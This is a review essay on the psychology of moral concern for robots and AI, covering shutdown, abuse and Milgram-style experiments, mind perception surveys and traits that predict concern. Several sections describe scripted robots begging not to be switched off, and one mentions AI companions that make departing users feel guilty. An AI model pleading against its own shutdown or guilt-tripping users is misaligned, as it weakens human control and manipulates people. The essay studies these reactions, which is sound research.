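In an earlier experiment, all 38 people in the analysis switched off a robot that begged to stay on. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had them play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a tabletop robot with an expressive face. Participants knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot begged when a researcher told them to switch it off, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

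Participants took 34.5 seconds on average to switch off the robot if it had been agreeable and given good advice, and 11.8 seconds if it had not been agreeable and had given poor advice. But the groups had only 8 to 11 people each, and the time included listening to the robot beg. The robot begged in every version, so the experiment can't show whether begging made any difference.

The instructions may explain why the two experiments had different results. Bartneck and colleagues told people to switch the robot off, while Horstmann and colleagues told them they could. But Horstmann's participants on average rated this statement about halfway between a request and a free choice, so some of those who switched Nao off may have thought they had been told to.

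People's attitudes toward robots also matter. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, the plea made no clear difference to how long people with very negative attitudes waited. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. This result from another team supports the role of attitudes, but it doesn't show how much a plea changes what people do.

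A robot's shutdown may upset people even if the robot doesn't plead. The main finding of *It was Tragic* is that people reacted immediately and very negatively to a robot's ordinary shutdown. Someone who doesn't know what a normal shutdown looks like could think a robot that suddenly goes limp has died.

### Children who watched a robot protest

Children often disapprove of how someone treats a robot without saying so at the time. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 American children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot that a researcher secretly controlled. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. After about 15 minutes, another researcher interrupted the game and led Robovie to a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

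Afterwards, 54% of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. The figure for Robovie was 57% among 9-year-olds, 70% among 12-year-olds and 37% among 15-year-olds.

Kahn and colleagues also used a stricter test, counting a child as morally objecting only if the child gave a moral reason, such as fairness or Robovie's feelings, and said the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time. By this standard, 31% objected to putting Robovie in the closet and 74% to putting a person there.

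Yet at most 4% of the children said anything while it happened, although 58% looked at the researcher they already knew. The children may have cared but stayed silent because nobody had asked for their opinion and children may find it hard to contradict an adult. To interpret their silence, we would need to know how many would have spoken up for a person.

The children also thought Robovie deserved some kinds of protection but not others. When given a story about a world without humans, 79% said it would be wrong for aliens to crush Robovie for recycling. Only 11% said a person should not be able to sell it.

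Robovie protested in front of every child, so the study doesn't show how much the protest contributed. Comparing Robovie with a broom doesn't help much, because Robovie can also talk, play and hug. A better comparison would be a Robovie that went into the closet without protesting.

### Shocks and hammers

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks if an experimenter told them to. Slater, Antley and colleagues repeated the procedure in virtual reality with 34 people in London (*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, 2006). Participants gave a computer-animated woman a memory test and a "shock" for each wrong answer, up to 20 in all. They knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

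Twenty-three participants saw and heard the woman, who complained, demanded to stop and eventually slumped forward. The other 11 met her briefly, then saw only her typed answers, which included no protests.

| Measure | Saw and heard her | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 of 23 | 11 of 11 |
| Wanted to stop early | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
| Typical wait when she stopped answering near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
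| Average heart rate, before the test and at its end | 70 and 78 | 78 and 79 |

The difference in how many people stopped early could be due to chance, but the differences in wanting to stop and in waiting are too large for that. Slater and colleagues left one person who had stopped after only five shocks out of the results, so compliance was slightly lower than the table shows. Two people tried to help her by stressing the correct answer as they read out the options. Another participant said she had to keep reminding herself that nobody real was being hurt.

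This is good evidence that distress can affect people who know it is fake. It doesn't show which sign of distress affected them, because the text-only version removed the woman's face, voice and protests at once. The character also represented a human, so people might react less strongly to an obvious machine.

Pleading did less to protect a robot in the first experiment in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008). Twenty students and staff at a Dutch university taught the robot word pairs and shocked it for its mistakes. The robot shook its arms, said the shocks were hurting it and asked them to stop. The experimenter urged anyone who wanted to quit to continue, and all 20 went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's study that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40% of participants did so. The comparison is rough because the experiments took place decades apart in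 different countries.

All the participants obeyed, but they also showed compassion for the robot, so their obedience doesn't prove that they felt no concern. In one version of Milgram's experiment, 65% of people gave the maximum shock to someone they thought was a real person, and presumably most of them believed that people matter morally. Shock experiments test whether concern is strong enough to overcome an experimenter's pressure, so they can miss weaker concern.

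Bartneck and Hu also told 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. According to Horstmann and colleagues, all of them did it and most laughed or giggled, possibly from tension. Some of Slater and colleagues' participants giggled too.

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), the robot showed no distress. The researchers asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug, a toy robot insect, and then hit it with a mallet. Some first read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and liked to play. Others read a more neutral account of its time in the laboratory, and the rest read nothing.

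People waited an average of 5.4 seconds before hitting the toy after the story about Frank, 6.1 seconds after the neutral story and 3.5 seconds with no story. Each story's effect was barely statistically significant. Whether the toy had been moving made no clear difference overall. The stories had their clearest effect when it was motionless (6.5 seconds with a story, 2.6 without), perhaps because its simple movements didn't match the description. A few sentences of background can therefore delay people by a few seconds, even when a machine shows no sign of suffering.

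### Why distress might affect people

One explanation is that people respond to social behavior automatically. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people treat computers politely and socially without thinking, because humans evolved in a world where only other humans talked. This would explain why Slater and colleagues' participants reacted to a woman they knew was not real. It fits less well with the finding that a plea did not slow people who disliked robots, since a fully automatic response should depend less on attitudes.

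Another explanation is empathy. In Darling and colleagues' study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others waited 6.4 seconds before hitting the toy, while low scorers waited 3.6 seconds. Among people who saw a motionless toy, compassion correlated with longer waits if they had read a story (.37) but not if they had read nothing (−.12). Pity was also the most common reason for leaving Nao on. In experiments that Horstmann and colleagues summarize, watching someone torture a toy dinosaur robot increased people's physiological arousal and produced brain activity similar to that for a mistreated human.

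Surprise best explains why people took so long to switch off the businesslike Nao. It explains less convincingly why some people spared the robot, since only one person mentioned it. The robot's earlier manner also had no clear effect on whether people switched it off, but only 14 people left it on, so the study could have missed an effect.

People may also spare a robot without caring about it, because they worry about seeming cruel to others or to themselves. Participants in Horstmann and colleagues' study knew that cameras were recording them. In a survey described earlier, some people objected to harming AI because doing so reflected bad character.

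These explanations can all be partly true, but the following experiments could help separate them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | Make some people think for a minute before deciding | They spare the robot less often |
| Empathy | Compare a frightened plea with an equally unexpected, unemotional request | The frightened plea saves more robots, especially among compassionate people |
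| Surprise | Warn some people that the robot will object | They hesitate much less |
| Worry about seeming cruel | Let some people decide with no cameras or witnesses | They spare the robot less often |

The last experiment would not rule out worries about one's own character, because people still know what they did. Researchers could test for these worries by asking whether people mind as much if the robot switches itself off on a timer. Someone who cares about the robot should still mind, but someone who only wants to avoid being cruel should be relieved.

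### Chatbots that express distress

Chatbots can express emotion much more fluently than these older robots, whose lines researchers had scripted. When Americans compared descriptions of AIs, expressing emotions was among the features that most increased their concern for them. In the experiment reported in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 38 people who had seen a chatbot express emotion said that this made them sympathetic and willing to comfort it, and 28 people gave empathy as their reason for wanting to help it.

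These results show that a chatbot's emotional language can arouse sympathy, but comforting a chatbot takes only a few typed words. We can't tell from these results how many people would keep paying for a chatbot, or put up with a worse one, because it seemed upset.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment on a more everyday situation, saying goodbye. People chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell message and read its reply. They then rated how guilty they felt about leaving and how curious they were about what the chatbot would say next. Separate ratings are useful because either feeling could keep someone in a conversation, but curiosity is not concern for the chatbot, and even guilt might only reflect a habit of politeness.

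Evidence about how people react to losing a chatbot comes mainly from people who were already attached to one. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analyzed discussions in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions. Users' emotional reactions depended on what they thought had happened to the companion, who was responsible and whether the loss was reversible. A plea might work better against permanent deletion than against a temporary shutdown. But everyone switched off iCat even though the loss was permanent, perhaps because eight minutes with it was too short to form an attachment.

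None of these three studies tested whether people would delete a chatbot that asked them not to. Researchers could adapt Horstmann and colleagues' experiment to test this. They would give people a chatbot for a month, then offer them a better one if they deleted it. For half of them, the chatbot would object. Comparing how many people in each half kept their chatbot would show how much a plea matters when sparing a machine means giving up a better one.

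### Does hesitation show moral concern?

Hesitation alone is weak evidence of moral concern, because people pause for many reasons. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) describe an experiment in which a researcher told 65 adults in Glasgow to hit a Pepper robot, then stopped them once they stood up to do it. When asked what they had been thinking, some said they had seen the robot as a social being. Others had doubted that the mallet was real, needed time to understand the instruction, felt pressure to obey or worried about the cost, even though the researcher had told them the robot was easy to repair.

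Riddoch and Cross also point out that Bartneck and a colleague later acknowledged having no direct evidence for their idea that people hesitate because a robot seems alive, which they had proposed to stimulate discussion.

Darling and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that hesitation can involve concern. Their questionnaire measured compassion for others separately from personal distress, the tendency to feel anxious and uncomfortable when something bad happens to someone else. Compassionate people clearly waited longer before hitting the toy. People prone to personal distress waited only slightly longer (5.6 seconds versus 4.3), and that difference could be due to chance. This suggests that concern matters more than unease, but the study didn't test whether the two effects differed.

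Bystanders' reactions are also hard to interpret. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions*, studied people who saw someone abuse a robot. More of them said they had intervened when the robot was "empathetic" than when it was "indifferent", but more actually moved the indifferent robot in response to the abuse. They felt most distressed when the robot briefly shut down, not when it reacted emotionally. People who see a robot shut down may pity it, or they may fear that someone has broken it.

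We don't know whether people who hesitate also place machines closer to the center of their moral circle. Researchers who studied adults switching off, hitting or shocking machines measured things such as liking, stress and perceived intelligence, but did not ask participants to rank the machine against animals or people. Kahn and colleagues asked children about Robovie's moral standing, but gave them no decision to make.

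Comparisons between studies suggest that people's moral judgments of robots can differ a good deal from how they treat them. American adults rate robots and chatbots below ants, yet about 30% of Horstmann and colleagues' participants spared a robot that begged. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) found no significant difference between people's moral judgments of the abuse of humans and of robots in 16 video clips, but everyone in Bartneck's earlier experiment had shocked a robot to the maximum. One likely reason is that people watching a video are under no pressure to obey.

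Mistreatment may change how people see a machine. Pauketat describes a study in which people who read that a scientist had deliberately abused a robot thought it had more of a mind, and could feel more pain, than people who read that the scientist had done a good job. If researchers ask people how concerned they are about a robot only after it has begged or been hit, they may be measuring an attitude the experiment created.

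Researchers would do better to ask people a few weeks before the experiment where they place robots, have them decide whether to switch one off, and ask again a month later. If those who had placed robots closer to the center of their moral circle were more likely to spare one, their choices would partly reflect concern they already had. If the robot's plea worked equally well on everyone and placements didn't change, it would be more likely that people were reacting to an awkward moment.

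## How much depends on believing that a machine can feel?

People show more moral concern for a machine if they think it can feel, but that belief accounts for only part of their concern. They also show more concern for an AI that acts independently, even when they have read that it has no feelings. Some people feel sad about a mistreated robot even though they say it feels nothing.

### The mind perception hypothesis

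The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argue that people assign moral roles according to the kind of mind they see. People protect a baby as a moral patient because they think it has experience, the ability to feel, and they blame a burglar as a moral agent because they think the burglar has agency, the ability to plan and act. If a machine seems to plan but not to feel, their theory predicts that people will blame it when things go wrong but do little to protect it.

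The main early evidence came from an online survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Participants compared 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot that responded to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each version of the survey asked one question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. The researchers analyzed 2,399 completed surveys, which covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments.

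Answers about the 18 capacities varied mainly along two dimensions. Experience, which included hunger, fear and pain, accounted for 88% of the variation, and agency, which included self-control, memory and planning, accounted for another 8%. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, respondents rated the robot Kismet as having moderate agency, between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but only about as much experience as a dead person.

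Two of the personal judgments fit the hypothesis closely:

| Judgment | Correlation with experience | Correlation with agency |
|---|---|---|
| Harming this character would be more painful for me | .85 | .26 |
| This character would deserve more punishment for causing a death | .22 | .82 |

These correlations are across only 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so the survey couldn't show why people care more about some machines than others. The first question also asked how painful respondents would find it to harm a character, rather than whether doing so would be wrong. When respondents chose which character to save from destruction, both dimensions mattered.

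Consciousness was almost as closely related to the agency dimension (.69) as to the experience dimension (.71), so someone who calls a chatbot conscious may mean that it understands things rather than that it can suffer.

### Does the hypothesis fit current AI systems?

Ladak and colleagues' 2025 survey is a better test for machines because it covered 14 AI systems. Participants rated each system's experience (how far it can feel pain and pleasure) and agency (how far it can plan and control itself) from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimated how these ratings predicted moral patiency and moral agency, using nearly 6,900 sets of ratings:

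moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.43 × experience + 0.20 × agency

moral agency = 31.54 + 0.26 × experience + 0.28 × agency

If two AIs seem equally able to plan, but one scores 10 points higher on experience, the first equation predicts that it will score 4.3 points higher on moral patiency. Scoring 10 points higher on agency instead would add only 2 points. Perceived experience therefore predicted concern for AIs more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did, as the hypothesis implies.

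The second equation fits less well, because perceived experience predicted an AI's moral responsibility about as strongly as perceived agency did. When Ladak and colleagues added the 12 other entities, such as humans, animals and a rock, experience was still linked to responsibility for AIs, but not for the other entities. Perhaps people find it odd to blame a machine that feels nothing, since it couldn't regret the harm or mind being punished.

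Together, perceived experience and agency also explained only 18% of the variation in AIs' moral patiency. Jennie, the robot puppy, scored 16.87 for experience and 21.85 for agency. The first equation predicts a moral patiency of 28.8 from those scores, but Jennie's was 35.92. People must have had other reasons to care about it, such as its resemblance to a real puppy.

Being an AI also seems to lower the moral patiency people grant an entity. The researchers' model of all 26 entities predicts that a non-AI with Jennie's exact ratings for experience and agency would get about 14 more points of moral patiency than an AI with the same ratings. Part of that gap reflects the river, which people value highly without thinking it has a mind, so the figure doesn't measure only prejudice against machines.

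All these links are correlational. A person who already likes Jennie may give it generous ratings on every question.

### Why people care about machines they think feel nothing

Both Roomba and Jennie scored much higher for moral patiency than for experience. Roomba's scores were 18.41 and 4.86. The two scores come from different questions and can't be compared directly, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people give Roomba more concern than its feelings would justify. Much of Roomba's score probably also reflects imprecise use of the slider, as the rock's does.

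There are several possible explanations for the higher scores. The four AIs rated highest in moral patiency all have bodies, but so does Roomba, which came last, so a body alone isn't enough. Some participants may have been thinking of an owner's loss or of what cruelty does to a person's character. Others may have thought that a machine probably feels nothing, but that even a small chance of pain calls for some care.

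Emotions can also conflict with beliefs. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people watched videos of humans abusing robots. One participant wrote that although the robot had no feelings, the video "made me feel a bit sad for some reason". Others gave the same belief as their reason for not minding. One said the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". So the belief that robots don't feel makes some people indifferent, but not everyone. But sadness isn't quite the same as moral concern, since people can be sad about a broken vase.

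### Telling people that a robot has feelings

To find out whether perceived feeling causes concern, researchers have to change what people believe about a machine. Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) did this with stories in *Saving the robot or the human?* In their first experiment, described earlier, people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save injured humans after reading a story that gave it human qualities, such as compassion or thoughts of its own.

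That story could have worked by suggesting that the robot had feelings, intelligence or both, so the second experiment compared stories about a robot's feelings with stories about its ability to act on its own initiative. *Caring About Robots* (2019) reports that the stories about feelings had the larger effect. LMU says many participants who read about a robot's emotions said they would let the injured humans die to spare it. Overall, people were still more willing to sacrifice robots than humans.

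Probably few people would choose a robot over a group of injured strangers in real life. The dilemma was hypothetical, and some participants may have treated it as a film plot, where a robot with feelings is a character like any other. The experiment is less reliable as a measure of how many lives people would give up for a machine than as evidence that feelings matter more than initiative.

In another team's online experiment, reported in *Sacrificing the One for the Many* (2020), participants decided whether to sacrifice a human, a dog or a human-looking robot, each with a neutral or humanizing description. Contrary to expectation, the description made no significant difference to whom they sacrificed. They spared the dog about as often as the human, and sacrificed the robot more often than either. This doesn't contradict the mind perception hypothesis, because most people already believe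 that dogs feel, and a humanizing description may not have convinced participants that the robot did.

### Separating sentience from autonomy

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports the most detailed experiments on this question. American adults read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals. In the sentient version, it had moods and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came into the room. In the comparison versions, Corion was described as lacking these abilities. All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped for the day.

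The first experiment varied only autonomy, and the second varied only sentience. The third and fourth combined them, so that Corion had both, one or neither. Participants then answered questions about robots and AIs in general, including:

- Moral treatment, for example whether AIs deserve respect
- Fairness, for example whether considerations of fairness apply to AIs
- Threat, for example whether AIs may harm future generations

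The table shows how much each description raised the answers, in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | People | Corion described as | Moral treatment | Fairness | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomous | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
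| 2 | 256 | Sentient | 0.24* | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomous | 0.22 | 0.14* | 0.24 |
| 3 | 741 | Sentient | 0.41 | 0.26 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomous | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentient | 0.28 | 0.24 | No clear effect |

Both descriptions increased moral concern, sentience by about 0.32 standard deviations and autonomy by about 0.25, averaged across the experiments and weighted by sample size. That difference is too small to show that sentience matters more. The researchers' own analysis found clearly larger effects for sentience, but it combined moral concern with other outcomes, such as how much of a mind people saw in Corion.

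Autonomy may increase concern partly by making people think that an AI can feel. In the first experiment, participants who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 100) than those who read about the non-autonomous version. But autonomy also increased concern in the later experiments, where participants were told explicitly that Corion had no moods or emotions. This suggests that people value autonomy itself, unless participants didn't fully believe what they were told.

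In the fourth experiment, participants showed clearly less concern for AIs when Corion had neither ability, but giving it both did not reliably increase concern compared with giving it one. Because the comparison versions explicitly described Corion as lacking each ability, part of the effect may have come from portraying it as unusually limited. An experiment could measure how much by adding a version with no information about Corion's mind.

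The effects on concern were also small compared with the changes in belief. In the second experiment, the description raised Corion's perceived sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100, but raised agreement that fairness applies to AIs by only about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. This may be partly because people read about one imaginary AI but answered about AIs in general. A question about Corion itself might have produced a larger effect.

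Autonomy made AI seem more threatening in all three experiments that tested it, though the effect was slight in the largest one. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, which did not specify how autonomous Corion was, so people may have assumed that an AI with feelings could also act on them. Sentience raised support for banning advanced AI in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Designing an AI to seem independent could therefore make people both more concerned for it and more afraid of it. If an AI seems to feel but cannot act freely, people might be concerned for it without the added fear.

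### What people believe about AI experience

Few people believe that present AI systems have feelings, which may explain some of the low concern for them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The table shows the median answers. Only some respondents estimated the chance of AI having subjective experience by fixed dates, because others answered a different version of the question.

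| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that it will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Confidence needed to give an AI some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

A typical American thought there was a 5% chance that AI had experience, but wanted to be 67% sure before giving it moral consideration. Someone with those views could care a great deal about suffering and still feel no obligation to a chatbot. But opinions differed widely. Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI already had experience averaged 12%, far above the median of 1%, so a minority must have thought it fairly likely.

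People may have raised their estimates as AI has improved since 2024. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books, but most AI researchers disagreed. As AI systems do more of this work, some people may conclude that the systems feel, while others may decide that therapy and writing don't require feelings.

Other surveys seem to find much more belief in AI minds. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a study in which most American participants attributed at least some phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience) to language models. This can be consistent with Ladak and colleagues' finding that people think ChatGPT can feel about as much as a rock. A person who chooses 3 on a scale from 0 to 100 has attributed "some" experience to a machine but hardly believes that it feels anything. The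 word "consciousness" may also make people think of understanding, which they attribute to chatbots more readily than they attribute pain.

People who were confident that an AI could feel would probably still care less about its welfare than about that of animals. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems that do have subjective experience, both groups were much less supportive of protecting their welfare than of protecting animals or the environment. Support was closer to the level for businesses. Large majorities also wanted such AIs to behave honestly and be held accountable for their actions, while few supported letting them vote or become citizens. Respondents thus saw feeling machines as moral agents at least as readily as moral patients, which is hard to explain if experience mainly makes something a patient.

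### Does concern make people see a mind?

Caring about a machine could also lead people to believe that it feels. Suppose Nina has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year. She may care about it because she thinks it feels, or she may have come to think it feels because she cares about it. A survey taken at one moment would show the same correlation in both cases.

Gray and Wegner's own theory allows for this. It holds that people understand a moral act as involving one party who acts and another who is affected. When people see what looks like a cruel act, they tend to see its target as a suffering victim, even if the target is a machine, a tendency psychologists call "dyadic completion".

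Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ran two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, in which participants read about a robot called George. In one version, a scientist regularly oiled its circuits, and in the other he stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. People who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain. The researchers found no evidence that this effect was weaker when the text said that George had no emotional abilities.

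But once Wieringa and colleagues accounted for perceived pain, people saw less mind in the stabbed robot than in the oiled one. People may have seen George as both a victim in pain and an object that could be treated like equipment. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) found in an experiment with 253 people that harm increased the mind people saw in robots, so the basic effect does not depend on one research team.

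Treating a robot kindly can have a similar effect. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017), 129 people in Japan imagined that a relative's household robot had broken down. Depending on the version, the participant or the relative either repaired it or only moved it to the next room. Participants who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure, gave it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away than those who imagined moving it. Imagining that the relative repaired it made no clear difference.

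Tanibe and colleagues argue that helping a robot made people see it as capable of pleasure, which made them care more about it. Their statistical analysis fits this sequence, but people also dislike throwing away something they have just fixed, even a bicycle, and that could explain the result. If helping had led participants to think of the robot as a being with feelings, they might also have become more reluctant to hit it with a bat, but they did not. The groups were also small, with about 32 people each.

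These experiments show that people's view of a machine's mind depends on how someone treats it. They don't directly show that concern or attachment creates belief in a mind, because the researchers varied only the treatment. Belief and concern could also reinforce each other. For example, Nina might begin by being polite to her chatbot, start to suspect that it enjoys their conversations, and then feel guilty about missing one.

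### The relational view

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to begin by asking whether a machine can feel. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that moral standing arises in relationships, rather than from properties that an entity must have before anyone owes it anything. People decide that they shouldn't kick a dog without first inspecting its nervous system. They live with dogs, name them and grieve for them, and on this view the dog's standing grows out of that shared life.

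One argument against basing moral standing on feeling is that nobody can observe another being's experience directly, so a test based on feeling may never give an answer for machines. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) also criticizes reasoning about an entity's properties from a distance. He emphasizes how language and appearance shape moral thinking. For example, calling a robot "she" instead of "it" can change how people respond to it before they learn anything new about its abilities. He recommends less certainty and more patience in judging moral standing.

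The relational view has some support as a description of how people behave. In Ladak and colleagues' study, people who were more familiar with AI gave it slightly more moral patiency, even after the researchers accounted for perceived experience and agency. This is weak evidence, because people who already care about AI may use it more. Tanibe and colleagues found an effect only when participants imagined helping the robot themselves. The guilt some users felt about deleting Replika also seems to depend on a relationship, though those users may have believed it could feel.

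Other results are hard to explain if only relationships matter. The participants in Nijssen and colleagues' experiments had no relationship with the robot, but a story about its feelings still made them less willing to sacrifice it. Whether Corion could feel also mattered to participants who had known it for only a few minutes.

None of this can show whether relationships give machines moral standing, since that is a question for ethics. The main objection to the relational view is that a being could suffer without having a relationship with anyone. For example, an AI that can feel pain might be running alone on a server its owner has forgotten. Singer would say its pain matters no matter how little anyone cares about it. The relational view seems to give this AI no moral standing, though it might give a good deal to a doll that a family adores.

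Those who base moral standing on relationships can reply that judging by properties has also worked badly, since people have often denied that slaves, foreigners or animals had the qualities that supposedly mattered. They can also say that people have a responsibility to be open to new relationships, including with beings they have so far ignored. That second reply helps, but it is hard to explain why anyone should look for a forgotten AI and not a forgotten toaster without mentioning that the AI might be in pain.

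## Which people extend moral concern to machines?

People tend to show more concern for machines if they are science fiction fans, feel positively about AI, see something like life in technology, and don't think that artificial beings automatically count for less. Children show more concern than adults, and young adults show more than older ones. People who care about many kinds of people and animals show only slightly more concern for machines. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from the United States.

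### Traits that go with concern for AI

Pauketat and Anthis tested a wide range of traits in their 2021 survey of 283 American adults, the one in which people placed robots and AI on the fringes of the moral circle. They grouped the traits into five families:

- Perspective: planning for the future, and thinking of actions abstractly (eating as "getting nutrition") or concretely (as "chewing and swallowing")
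- Relational: preferring a society in which some groups dominate others, and identifying as a science fiction fan
- Expansive: having friends and family who put humans first, tending to anthropomorphize, feeling like a global citizen, being open to new experiences, and techno-animism, the belief that technological objects can have a soul, spirit or life force
- Technological: getting on well with technology, seeing humans and AI as connected, feeling that AI threatens jobs or human identity, and substratism, which means giving an entity less moral weight because it is not made of biological material
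- Affective: positive and negative emotions toward AI

The table shows how well some of these traits predicted three outcomes. Each coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the trait rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks coefficients that were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The published figures for the first column measured exclusion, so their signs are reversed here.

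| Trait | Agreeing that fairness applies to AIs | Mind seen in future AIs | Size of moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −.48 | −.30 | −.18* |
| Techno-animism | .38 | .28 | .02* |
| Science fiction fan | .36 | .30 | .07* |
| Positive emotions toward AI | .29 | .19 | .08* |
| Seeing humans and AI as connected | .15 | .18 | .00* |
| Friends and family put humans first | −.15 | −.03* | −.09* |
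| Feeling like a global citizen | .16* | .16* | .23 |
| Thinking abstractly | .00* | −.01* | .19 |
| Variation explained by all traits and demographics | 70% | 44% | 17% |

The coefficients are not fully comparable because Pauketat and Anthis added the families to their analysis one at a time, in the order listed above. Each coefficient allows only for traits in the same family or an earlier one. The coefficient for being a science fiction fan therefore allows for fewer traits than the one for positive emotions, which allows for traits in every other family.

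Some of the strongest predictors overlap with what they predict. One statement used to measure substratism was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Someone who agrees with that will probably not say that fairness applies to AIs. The statement also isn't about what AIs are made of, so a person could agree with it only because they think machines feel nothing. The positive emotions overlap with moral concern too, because they included compassion, which is hard to separate from it.

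The link with science fiction fandom is more informative, because the statement "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" isn't about how people should treat robots. Novels and films may make people more sympathetic to machines by showing them the world from an android's point of view. But people who already sympathize with machines may also be more likely to enjoy such stories, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

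Several traits predicted moral concern less well than the researchers expected. Planning for the future, preferring social hierarchies, feeling threatened by AI and having negative emotions toward it made little difference. A general tendency to anthropomorphize predicted only how much mind people saw in current AIs and how much they valued those AIs' feelings.

The result for threat is weak evidence against the idea that people withhold concern from machines because they feel threatened by them, an explanation raised earlier for why people favor well-behaved AIs. The questions about threats to human identity had low internal consistency (alpha = .50), and people answered them before ChatGPT existed. The survey was also a poor test of attitudes to hierarchy, because participants leaned liberal and averaged 2.26 out of 7 on that measure, so few of them strongly favored hierarchies.

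Gender, race, income, education, religion and diet were not clearly linked to seeing minds in future AIs or to agreeing that fairness applies to AIs. More conservative participants were somewhat less likely to agree that fairness applies (.17), but this link was not quite significant after the correction.

### Three dimensions of concern

Pauketat and Anthis's factor analysis found six groups among 38 answers, which the researchers sorted into three broader dimensions.

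| Dimension | Groups of answers |
|---|---|
| Mind perception | Emotions in current AIs; emotions in future AIs; thinking ability in current and future AIs |
| Psychological expansion | Concern for neighbors, refugees, murderers, chimpanzees, chickens and similar entities; concern for apple trees, robots and AIs |
| Practical consideration | Fairness toward AIs, support for their rights, willingness to campaign for them, and the value of future AIs' feelings |

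The three dimensions are the researchers' interpretation rather than a direct result of the statistics. A six-factor model fitted the answers moderately well (.88 on an index where researchers usually want at least .90), but a three-factor model fitted poorly (.68). The dimensions also overlap, since the robot and AI ratings fitted practical consideration about as well as psychological expansion.

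Still, the distinction between the dimensions is useful. People who agreed that fairness applies to AIs strongly tended to support policies to protect them as well (a correlation of .81), but the link between that belief and seeing a mind in current AIs was only half as strong (.41). Some people must therefore think that fairness applies to AIs even though they see little mind in current ones.

One reason may be that they are thinking about the future. Participants' views on whether AIs can think formed a single group covering current and future AIs, but their views on whether AIs have emotions formed two groups, one for current AIs and one for future AIs. Agreement that fairness applies to AIs was also more closely related to how much people valued the feelings of future AIs (.77) than those of current ones (.59). A person might support rights for AI today because they expect machines to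 suffer in 2050, without believing that their phone suffers now.

### Does a wide moral circle include machines?

Pauketat and Anthis found only weak links between scores on their shortened Moral Expansiveness Scale and other measures of concern for AI. This suggests that concern for beings such as refugees and chickens does not easily carry over to AI.

| Measure | Correlation with moral expansiveness |
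|---|---|
| Support for AI rights policies | .30 |
| Agreeing that fairness applies to AIs | .26 |
| Value of future AIs' feelings | .25 |
| Value of current AIs' feelings | .24 |
| Willingness to campaign for AI rights | .24 |
| Mind seen in future AIs | .16 |
| Mind seen in current AIs | .08 (not significant) |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only 9% of the variation. The link between concern for people and animals and concern for machines is probably weaker than that, because two of the 12 entities on the shortened scale were robots and AI, so caring about machines automatically raised a person's score.

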